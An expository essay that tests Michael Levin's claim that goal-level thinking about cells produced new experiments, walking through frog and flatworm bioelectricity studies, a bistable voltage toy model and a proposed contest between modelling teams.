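Levin says that his group has done experiments other approaches didn't suggest, because it thinks about what cells are working to build. We could stipulate how the tenant thought of putting a lamp beside the thermostat because we invented that case, but with real experiments we have to work out where the idea came from. Levin's group has published four experiments on frogs and flatworms that are good test cases. For each, we can ask what the researchers expected beforehand and whether someone who never mentioned goals would have done the same experiment.

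### Voltages in cells that aren't nerves

Most animal cells, including skin and gut cells, keep a small voltage across their outer membrane, usually with the inside negative. As *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment* explains, this *resting potential* depends on how easily each kind of ion can cross the membrane and how strongly differences in concentration and charge drive it across. A cell is *hyperpolarised* when its inside becomes more negative and *depolarised* when it becomes less negative. Neighbouring cells can exchange ions through *gap junctions*, channels that connect their interiors. *Bioelectric signalling* is the influence of these slowly changing voltages on how cells divide, move and specialise. Researchers can see the voltages with a fluorescent dye and change them with drugs, or by injecting an embryo with RNA from which its cells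 make extra ion channels.

### Faces that correct themselves

In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole* (2012), Vandenberg, Adams and Levin disabled a proton pump in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. This disturbed the cells' voltage, acidity and gene activity, and the tadpoles developed a wide range of facial defects. The researchers then measured how the tadpoles' faces changed shape as they grew, and found that some of the defects corrected themselves before metamorphosis.

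Displacing the organs helps test whether they pursue a goal or make a fixed series of movements. On the goal-level reading in *Bioelectric networks*, the displaced organs take new paths and travel different distances, as needed, to form a normal frog's face. If the movements were fixed, an organ that started a millimetre too far back would finish about a millimetre too far back, much like the preset beetle that walks back to the dung pile.

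The defects that remain matter as much as the ones that disappear, since they would show what a set point for the face leaves out. The faces of normal tadpoles also become more alike before metamorphosis, so some of the correction may be part of ordinary growth. Biologists also don't know how the correction works. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* reports that it doesn't depend on thyroid hormone, and that it remained unclear how the animals detect a defect.

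Researchers already knew that embryos can often counteract disturbances, and Vandenberg and colleagues set out to measure this ability. A goal-level model gives a researcher a good reason to keep deformed tadpoles and watch them, but so does any model with feedback between neighbouring organs. The experiment also didn't provide a way to make a tadpole build a different face.

### Worms that only look normal

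The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* can regrow its head and tail from a piece of its trunk. For *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off worms and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. A quarter of the trunks grew a head at each end. Octanol washes out of a worm within a day, but the change is permanent. When the researchers later cut off both heads in plain water, two heads grew back every time.

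*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes earlier studies that produced two-headed worms by blocking gap junctions or opening chloride channels, and says that drugs acting on the worms' neurotransmitters can also produce them. The new step was to examine the 72% of worms that had regrown one head and one tail, on which researchers usually assume the treatment has failed. Durant and colleagues cut these worms again in plain water, in some cases eight weeks after the first cut, and 23% grew two heads.

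| Worms before cutting | Treatment after cutting | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | Nearly 600 | 25% two heads, 72% normal-looking |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | 100% two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% two heads |
| Two-headed | Hyperpolarising drug | 102 | 34% one head |
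| Normal-looking after octanol | Hyperpolarising drug | 100 | 1% two heads |

About the same proportion of the normal-looking worms change each time the researchers cut them. If a quarter change per round, about 32% (0.75⁴) will still look normal after four rounds.

The researchers then looked for a hidden difference between these worms and untreated ones. The head and tail genes they checked were active in the same places, and dividing stem cells were distributed in the same way. In an untreated worm the head is depolarised compared with the tail, but a voltage dye showed that in the treated worms the tail was depolarised too.

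Durant and colleagues concentrated on treated worms that later grew two heads, all of which had a depolarised tail. Their measurements therefore show that the probability of a depolarised tail is high among worms that later grow two heads. To predict what a particular worm will do, an investigator needs the probability that a worm with a depolarised tail will later grow two heads. If all the normal-looking treated worms have depolarised tails, as the researchers assume in their model, that probability is only about a quarter.

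The dye pictures also suggested a remedy, and here the researchers did predict beforehand that if depolarisation at the rear leads to a second head, hyperpolarising the worm should prevent one. They cut two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that hyperpolarises flatworm tissue by blocking an ion pump. About a third regrew only one head, and these worms stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 control worms, which received only the solvent, regrew two heads.

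This comes close to goal editing, because a brief treatment changes the body that the worm rebuilds after later injuries. In TAME, Levin calls such a target shape a set point that can change while the hardware stays the same. He gives the example of deer, in which a wound to an antler can lead to an extra branch at the same place in later years, after the deer has shed the injured antler.

If octanol and SCH-28080 adjust a set point, they do so crudely. The set point has two known values, and each drug produces the intended one in only a quarter to a third of worms. The normal-looking worms also fit the idea of an edited goal rather badly, because an animal whose goal was two heads should regrow two, and most of these worms regrow one. In Durant and colleagues' model, a signal that normally runs from head to tail maintains the memory of the body plan. The depolarised tail in these worms interrupts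 that signal, so head-building and tail-building compete at random after each cut. If the model is right, the researchers broke the set point in these worms without replacing it.

The decision to cut the normal-looking worms again is the best evidence from the four experiments that a goal-level model helped. Someone who distinguishes a worm's current body from the one it would rebuild has an obvious reason to check both. But a geneticist might have had the same idea without such a model. Geneticists routinely breed from healthy-looking animals to see whether they carry a hidden trait, and cutting these flatworms is much like breeding them, since they usually reproduce by splitting in two.

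Thinking in terms of goals contributed less to the choice of SCH-28080. Earlier work had shown that the drug hyperpolarises flatworms and suppresses extra heads, so anyone who knew this could have tried it on two-headed worms. They might not have expected the change to last after the drug was gone, but a model that includes a stored target gives researchers a reason to ask whether it would.

### Eyes on the gut

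In *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis* (2012), Pai, Aw and colleagues first used a dye to map voltage in normal frog embryos. They found two small clusters of cells that were about 10 millivolts more negative than their neighbours. These cells later become part of the eyes. When the researchers depolarised that region, 46% to 48% of tadpoles had malformed eyes, depending on the channel used. Depolarising cells on the belly side had no significant effect on the eyes.

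The researchers then changed the voltage throughout the embryo by injecting each cell of four-cell embryos with RNA for a faulty potassium channel, which depolarises cells. About 20% of the tadpoles grew patches of eye tissue in the wrong places, and 7.5% grew complete extra eyes, with a lens and a retina. Most of the extra tissue was in the head, but some tadpoles had eyes on the gut and lens tissue in the tail. The treatment also damaged the normal eyes of about a quarter of the tadpoles.

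In another test using a different potassium channel, 17 of 72 embryos grew extra eye tissue. When the researchers also blocked calcium channels, only 2 of 44 did, so calcium entering the cells probably passes the signal on.

The order of the experiments shows fairly clearly that the idea came from seeing a voltage pattern where eyes form. The researchers then removed the pattern to test whether eyes need it, and created it elsewhere to test whether it was enough to make an eye. Developmental biologists run both tests on any suspected signal, whether or not they think of tissues as having goals. A model that included only genes would probably have missed the result, since *Pax6* alone can't start an eye so far from the head, but a mechanism-level model can include voltages as well as genes.

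Growing an eye on the gut was new, but it doesn't meet our definition of a *novel intervention*, because nothing in the paper suggests that a goal-level model led to it. It may not be goal editing either. Pai and colleagues showed that a change in voltage can trigger eye formation, but not that the tissue then works towards completing the eye. Someone could test this by removing part of a half-formed extra eye and checking whether the nearby cells replace it.

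### Where the HCN2 channel came from

The fourth experiment is the closest to medicine. Pai, Pietak and colleagues (2018), in *HCN2 Rescues brain defects by enforcing endogenous voltage pre-patterns*, exposed frog embryos to nicotine while their brains were forming. About 60% developed major brain defects, compared with about 7% of untreated embryos. Among exposed embryos that also received RNA for HCN2, an ion channel found mainly in the heart and nervous system, the rate was about 6%. With a disabled version of the channel, the rate was about 70%. The researchers did the experiment three times, with more than 50 embryos in each group.

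They also used mild electric shocks to train tadpoles to avoid red light. All 25 untreated tadpoles learned, but only about 12% of the 26 exposed to nicotine did, even though the researchers had picked healthy-looking ones. With HCN2, 85% of 20 tadpoles learned.

Pai and colleagues injected the RNA when the embryo had only two cells, well before they added the nicotine. The experiment, which they call a rescue, therefore shows that HCN2 can protect a developing brain, but it does not test whether HCN2 could repair one that is already damaged.

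The research began with *Endogenous Gradients of Resting Potential Instructively Pattern Embryonic Neural Tissue* (Pai, Lemire and colleagues, 2015), which found that the cells lining the neural tube, the future brain, are normally hyperpolarised and that disrupting this pattern causes malformations. For the nicotine study, the researchers used BETSE, a program that calculates voltages across a tissue from its ion concentrations and channels. In the simulation, nicotine depolarised the neural tube, bringing its voltage closer to that of the surrounding tissue.

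They then simulated adding an imaginary channel to every cell. To restore the contrast, the channel had to open only in cells already hyperpolarised and hyperpolarise them further. From the simulation, they predicted that HCN2 would do both.

Whether HCN2 hyperpolarises a cell depends on the fluid outside it. The channel lets through potassium and, less easily, sodium. If sodium crosses r times as easily as potassium, an open channel pulls the cell towards a voltage of roughly

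V = 25 mV × ln[(K_out + r · Na_out) / (K_in + r · Na_in)]

where K and Na are the concentrations of potassium and sodium outside and inside the cell. The simulation used r = 0.2, with 0.5 and 10 millimoles per litre of potassium and sodium outside, and 91 and 21.3 inside. This gives

V = 25 mV × ln(2.5 / 95.26) ≈ −91 mV

The neural tube is normally at about −50 mV in the simulation, so opening HCN2 makes it more negative. If the same cells were in a fluid about as salty as mammalian blood, with 5 millimoles of potassium and 145 of sodium per litre, the formula would give −26 mV, and HCN2 would depolarise the neural tube, as nicotine does. Knowing what kind of brain the embryo is trying to build would not be enough to predict this reversal.

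The simulation's predictions were good but not perfect. It predicted that nicotine would depolarise the neural tube by about 15 mV, and the researchers measured about 15 mV. But it predicted that HCN2 alone would hyperpolarise the tube by about 30 mV, about twice what they measured.

So the choice of HCN2 came from a mechanism-level model. A goal-level model could still deserve some credit for the plan, which was to restore an early voltage pattern and leave the cells to build the brain. *HCN2 Channel-Induced Rescue of Brain Teratogenesis via Local and Long-Range Bioelectric Repair* says that enforcing this pattern restores the brain after various genetic, chemical and mechanical injuries. It makes sense for a doctor to aim at the pattern if the same treatment works whatever caused the damage.

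Yet the plan also follows from the 2015 result without any mention of goals. A healthy brain needs a certain voltage pattern and nicotine weakens it, so strengthening it should help. Doctors reason the same way when they give insulin to a patient who can't produce it. The embryos ended up with ordinary brains, so the experiment didn't edit a goal. HCN2 was a new and useful intervention, but researchers found it mainly through the simulation.

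### Many channels, one voltage

Levin's claim that many different channels can work if the voltage is right doesn't depend on who thought of HCN2. If it is true, an investigator who thinks in terms of voltage can find interventions that someone studying one protein at a time would miss.

The eye experiments support him. Pai and colleagues depolarised the eye region with one channel that carries positive ions and another that carries chloride. The two are not similar in sequence or structure, yet they caused malformed eyes at almost the same rate. Most of the other channels the researchers tried outside the eye region also produced extra eyes.

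Their most convincing test combined two channels with opposite effects. The faulty potassium channel depolarises cells, and another channel, Kv1.5, hyperpolarises them. Each alone produced extra eye tissue in 20% to 24% of embryos, but when the researchers injected both, only 2% had extra eyes. This is easy to explain if eyes form within a narrow range of voltages, because each channel would move some cells into the range and the two together would largely cancel out. The result would be much harder to explain if each channel affected eyes separately.

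Thinking about voltage can save a lot of work. Suppose an investigator has 60 drugs that act on ion channels, and testing each one on embryos takes a week, so testing them all takes 60 weeks. If she knows which voltage she needs, she can measure each drug's effect on voltage in an hour, which takes a week and a half for all 60, and then test only the three most promising on embryos, finishing in less than five weeks. Pai and colleagues add that a doctor could use whichever suitable channels the patient's tissue already has.

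This is a strong argument for studying voltage, but not for mentioning goals. Pai and colleagues compare voltage to the shape of the surface cells grow on, another physical property that affects how cells behave. The channels, like the anaesthetics, are interchangeable because they have the same physical effect.

*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* goes further and describes bioelectric patterns as "informational scaffolds that store rough anatomical setpoints". The flatworm experiments support this better than the eye experiments do. A two-headed worm regrows two heads whether a researcher cuts it or it splits by itself, so the altered pattern seems to guide rebuilding after different kinds of injury.

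### A switch with two settings

Someone who dislikes talk of goals can describe the same flatworms as an electrical circuit with more than one stable state. A light switch has two such states. If you push it less than halfway, it springs back, but if you push it further, it stays in the new position.

Cells can form a switch of this kind when a change in voltage causes further change in the same direction. HCN2, for example, opens in hyperpolarised cells and hyperpolarises them further. Pai and colleagues found signs of a similar loop in the eye region, where voltage and *Pax6* affect each other.

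A toy model shows how this might work in a worm. Let x be the voltage at the rear end, scaled so that −1 is typical of a tail and +1 of a head, and suppose x changes at the rate

x − x³

The rate is zero at −1 and +1, so the voltage stays there. If octanol pushes x from −1 to −0.2, the rate is about −0.19, and x falls back to −1 once the octanol is gone. If it pushes x to +0.2, the rate is about +0.19, so x rises to +1 and stays there. A drug that pushes x hard enough in the other direction returns it to −1.

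This model explains why a brief treatment can have a permanent effect and why a hyperpolarising drug can reverse it. If octanol pushes some worms further than others, the model also explains why only some of them change. It doesn't explain the worms that look normal but have an uncertain future. Durant and colleagues' signalling model covers those worms and gives the right proportions for treatments they had already carried out, but it would be more impressive if it also predicted the proportions for a new treatment.

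The circuit model and the goal-level model are compatible. A thermostat's set point is also a physical state of its parts, and Durant and colleagues describe the worm's voltage pattern as both a memory and a switch. With the circuit model, an investigator can predict that a weak dose will have no lasting effect and work out which kind of drug would reverse the change. But she can't learn from it that cells at the rear will build a complete head with a brain and eyes, which the goal-level model describes in a few words. Durant and colleagues were still trying to build a realistic simulation, including genes and chemical gradients, that would predict which interventions produce a desired body.

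The goal-level model therefore makes it easy to predict what a worm will do after the next cut, and it may help an investigator decide what is worth changing. To decide how to change it, the researchers relied on voltage and did not need to think of the cells as trying to do anything. They chose SCH-28080 because it hyperpolarises worms, and HCN2 because a simulation showed that it would sharpen a voltage pattern.

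### A contest between teams

The papers on worms, eyes and brains compare treated animals with untreated ones, not investigators who use different models, so they can't settle how much credit goal models deserve relative to other models. A contest between teams that use different models but have the same budget and data could settle this.

The contest could use an unsolved problem, such as protecting frog embryos from a toxin with no known remedy. It would need teams that think about the shape the tissue is trying to reach, teams that think about voltages and circuits without mentioning goals, and teams that think about genes and chemical signals. Without the circuit teams, the goal teams might win only because they had paid attention to voltage.

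Established researchers already have favourite models, so the organisers should use students, assign them to teams at random and train them all for the same length of time. Each team would submit ten interventions, and the laboratory would test them without knowing which team had suggested which.

Such a contest would have to be large. If 60% of goal teams and 30% of circuit teams would find something that works, the organisers would need about 42 teams of each kind, or 126 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The teams only have to write lists, so they could share one laboratory, whereas giving each team its own would be far too expensive. Many of their 1,260 suggestions would be the same, and the laboratory could test each distinct suggestion once.

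The teams could experiment even more cheaply on a simulated tissue whose workings they couldn't see. But whoever designed the simulation might decide in advance whether it behaved more like a simple circuit or more like something with a goal. The organisers could reduce this risk by using several simulations from designers who disagree.

If the goal teams did better than the circuit teams for the same cost, Levin would have good evidence that thinking about goals leads to discoveries. If the goal and circuit teams did equally well and both beat the gene teams, he would be right that biologists should work at a higher level than genes, but they would not need to go higher than voltage.
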